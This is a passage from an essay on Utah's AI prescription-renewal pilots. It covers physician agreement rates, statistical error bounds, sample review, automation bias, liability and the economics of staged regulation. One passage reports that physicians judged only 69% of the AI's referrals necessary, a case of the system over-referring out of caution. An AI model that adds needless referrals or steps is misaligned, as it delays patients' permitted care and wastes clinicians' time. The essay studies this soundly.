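Nolla said at the launch that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. Utah's first prescribing pilot provides more evidence. In that pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a human has already written for about 190 common drugs.

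After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, though the state thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary patients. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had postponed measuring most of them until later stages.

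The state published results after five months, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* called the programme controversial. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal decisions, and that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. The second physician therefore apparently sided with the AI on about two-thirds of the decisions the first had questioned. Physicians also thought that only 69% of the cases the AI referred to them needed a referral, which suggests the system errs on the side of caution. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

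These figures are encouraging, but a physician and an AI can agree and both be wrong, especially if both rely on an incomplete medical history. The reviewers also work for companies that need high agreement rates to advance. Nolla's chief medical adviser, for example, is one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. Gujarat's auditors had a similar conflict of interest. Utah's plan to have outsiders check the companies' data is therefore important, provided they re-examine some of the medical decisions as well as the totals.

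Physicians' organisations have been critical. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained about how late it had learned of the Doctronic agreement. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state's licensing division and AI office acknowledged in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah DOPL and OAIP, 2026) that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

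The state did not suspend the pilot, but it now discusses proposals with a working group from the board. It has also removed two drugs from the pilot and changed the test for reducing supervision. Originally, physicians could stop approving renewals in advance once the system had completed 250 renewals of any kind. Now it must complete 250 for each group of drugs before physicians can stop approving that group's renewals in advance.

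The American Medical Association's chief executive warned that AI without physician input poses serious risks, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something non-human. He is not necessarily against AI prescribing but wants it held to standards as rigorous as those for doctors, according to Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026).

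Some legal questions are also unsettled. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic. A state can waive only its own rules, however, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app might count as a medical device under federal law, in which case it might have needed the FDA's permission.

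### What a clean record proves

Even if the AI completes its first 100 prescriptions without an error, its true error rate could be well above zero. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake.

If a system makes no errors in *n* independent cases, the highest error rate that remains plausible is about 3/*n*. With a true error rate of *p*, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound because a system with a higher error rate would make at least one error in *n* cases more than 95% of the time.

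| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Nolla's first 100 cases can reveal whether the AI makes gross mistakes, and 500 can show that errors are uncommon. Neither sample is large enough to reliably detect a harm that affects one patient in 100,000.

The pilot's actual test is more lenient because it allows up to 5% disagreement. If physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the AI would pass, but the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be about 10%. This standard may be acceptable for acne, where two dermatologists might reasonably choose different creams, but it would be a poor fit for a drug whose helpful dose is close to a dangerous one.

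The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles, and the true error rate could be as high as 6% even if reviewers found no errors in 100 cases. The system and its patients must also stay the same, so a clean record is weaker evidence once the company updates its model.

In the third stage, physicians review only a sample of prescriptions, so they may miss rare errors. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 100 of them. If one prescription in 1,000 contains a serious error, they have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one such error within a year. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is about 1%. The reviews of reported side effects will catch some of the errors that the samples miss, but only when patients notice the harm and connect it with the treatment.

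Samples are much better at catching a sudden deterioration. If a faulty update caused errors in 5% of prescriptions, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one. Around 50 patients would have received the wrong treatment by the end of the month, and most could stop using the cream.

### Whether a human reviewer helps

Removing physicians from the process does harm only if they improve its decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse, presumably because they overruled good advice too often.

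This result supports loosening oversight as AI improves, since a reviewer who corrects a weak system's mistakes may do harm by overruling a strong one. However, the experiments used older AI systems and mostly measured average accuracy. A physician who makes slightly worse decisions in ordinary cases could still be worth having to catch a rare but dangerous mistake.

Reviewers can also trust AI too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan received advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of six cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had been trained to use AI critically. A physician who approves a long list of prescriptions may be similarly easy to mislead.

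Fear of lawsuits may push reviewers the same way. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when no AI was involved and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who disagrees with an AI therefore takes a legal risk, even with good reasons. Support for the patient fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, so telling juries about a system's error rate could reduce this pressure.

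The order of work also matters. In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan first probably also makes the review more independent, though it takes longer.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women, tested a way to reduce human review. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, the AI rated each scan for risk, and only high-risk scans went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the group screened normally. Fewer checks were at least as safe here because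 the AI directed the second reading to high-risk scans. Utah's 10% samples might find more errors if they also favoured difficult cases, with a random portion to catch cases that the AI wrongly rates as safe.

Less practice could eventually make reviewers worse. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found at least one such growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before its introduction. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. But a similar decline among Utah's reviewers would undermine the state's plan to return to full review after a serious failure, because the plan depends on physicians who can still review well.

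A draft bill that Utah published on 24 November 2026 would require "meaningful review" before an AI's decision reaches the patient. Nonalgorithmic explains that checking a sample of decisions would not qualify, nor would review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time. By this definition, the second and third stages of the acne pilot involve no meaningful review. Systems without it could operate only under a sandbox agreement, and those agreements are limited to three years. Unless the law also changes that limit, even a successful system would eventually have to return to full review.

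The draft would also make liability stricter where review is weaker. If a system acts before a clinician has checked its decision, patients could sue anyone who controls the system, including the developer, as a health care provider, and recover the full amount from any one of them. Shavell's factors support this approach for acne treatment, since a patient whose face is burned by a cream knows which app prescribed it.

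### Why taxes may not replace staged testing

Economists have asked whether this kind of staged permission is better than charging firms for the harm they do. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study a developer who is more optimistic about an AI system's risks than the rest of society. The system can harm people who never use it, so the developer has too little reason to hold it back.

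A numerical example shows why a tax on actual harm doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a system would provide $100 million of benefits a year. Society thinks there is a 30% chance that it would also do $400 million of harm a year, and a 70% chance that it would do none. The expected harm is $120 million a year, so releasing the system to everyone would lose $20 million a year on average. But the developer thinks the chance of harm is only 10%, so it expects to pay $40 million a year in tax and releases the system.

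The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance, based on society's estimate of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a tax can lead to the right decision about full release but may cause too much testing beforehand, because an optimistic developer expects the tests to lower the tax. The regulator cannot easily adjust the tax to correct this because it does not know what the developer believes.

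Their solution has two stages.

1. The regulator either approves the system for immediate release or requires a limited test, and decides how many people should take part.
2. After the test, the regulator uses what it has learned to permit full release or withdraw the system.

In the example, suppose a test on 1% of users would reveal whether the system is harmful. Exposing those users costs $200,000 on average. The regulator then releases the system only if it is harmless. There is a 70% chance of that, and the average benefit is $70 million a year. Society does far better this way than if the regulator released the system immediately or banned it.

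A test can also fail to reveal anything. In the model, the chance of learning something rises with the number of participants until it reaches certainty, so the regulator must choose a test large enough to be informative but small enough to limit the damage. Utah makes the same choice by capping the second stage at 500 patients.

Two assumptions limit how far the model applies. The first is that everyone can see the test results. Callander and Li, cited by Guerreiro and colleagues, find that when firms know more than the regulator, stronger competition between firms makes reliable information harder to get. Utah now has several companies in its prescribing pilots, so it has good reason to verify what they report. The second assumption is that a system does no further harm once the regulator withdraws it after the test. That is realistic for a prescribing app but not for an open-weight model.

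### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that makes industries more productive but might cause a disaster. In their model, the longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that the technology is safe. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't easily go back.

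They show that adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. They also show that if a technology's potential damage rises in proportion to its productivity, it should be adopted more slowly the faster it improves.

Suppose, for example, that an industry would gain $10 million by adopting an AI system this year rather than next, with a 2% chance of a disaster that leaves it dependent on a harmful system. Suppose also that the loss would be proportional to how powerful the system becomes over the next ten years. If the system improves by 5% a year, the loss is $400 million and the expected loss is $8 million, so the industry should adopt now. If it improves by 10% a year, the loss is about $637 million and the expected loss is nearly $13 million, so the industry should wait. Faster improvement makes a mistake more costly but doesn't increase the gain from starting a year earlier.

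This is close to a formal version of the rival argument for tighter control, but it depends heavily on the link between damage and productivity. If the possible damage stayed the same while the benefits grew, faster progress could justify faster adoption. A better acne app may help more patients without making its worst mistake any worse, whereas a model that gets better at finding software flaws could help attackers do more damage.

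The result also depends on society learning as time passes. If people learn mainly by using a technology, waiting may teach them little. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Gans (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for this reason, arguing that learning from use may justify faster adoption as long as the adoption can be reversed. A country that delays may also fall behind its rivals, or go without technology that could protect it from other dangers. These are reasons to weigh the harm from waiting against the harm from a disaster, and the balance will differ between AI that prescribes acne cream and AI that runs a power grid.

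### Which harms suit this approach

Acne treatment suits staged loosening unusually well. Common problems such as skin irritation would probably appear within the first few hundred patients. A patient can see a rash and report it, and can usually recover by stopping the treatment. The regulator can therefore discover and reverse a bad decision easily, and if the AI performs well, there is little reason to keep paying two physicians to approve every prescription.

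Even here, some harms could go unnoticed. Clindamycin is an antibiotic, and heavy antibiotic use helps resistant bacteria spread. A physician might correctly approve each prescription and never see that the app was contributing to resistance across the state. Someone would have to monitor the total number of prescriptions as well as the quality of each one.

Staged testing is much less suitable for rare disasters, because the testing could itself cause them. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a harm that occurs once in *N* uses takes about 3*N* uses without the harm, but if the harm does occur at that rate, 3*N* uses will cause it three times on average. To rule out a rash in 1% of patients, Utah needs about 300 patients, and the worst likely result is a few facial rashes. To rule out a catastrophe that occurs once in a billion uses of a frontier model, a developer would need three billion uses.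 A popular model might reach that number quickly, but nobody would accept a test that could cause three catastrophes.

Releasing a frontier model in stages can still help if early signs of danger appear before the worst harm, or if the first users are defenders who can use the time for repairs. The waiting period in Amodei's plan has a similar purpose. But if the stages are too small to reveal a danger, clean results from them can't justify removing safeguards against it.

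Utah's AI office applies a version of this principle by being less willing to test a system when the harm from a wrong answer would be greater and harder to undo. It has excluded controlled substances and emergency care from every prescribing pilot so far. These exclusions protect patients even when nobody knows the AI's error rate, and a pharmacist can see at once if the system has prescribed an excluded drug.
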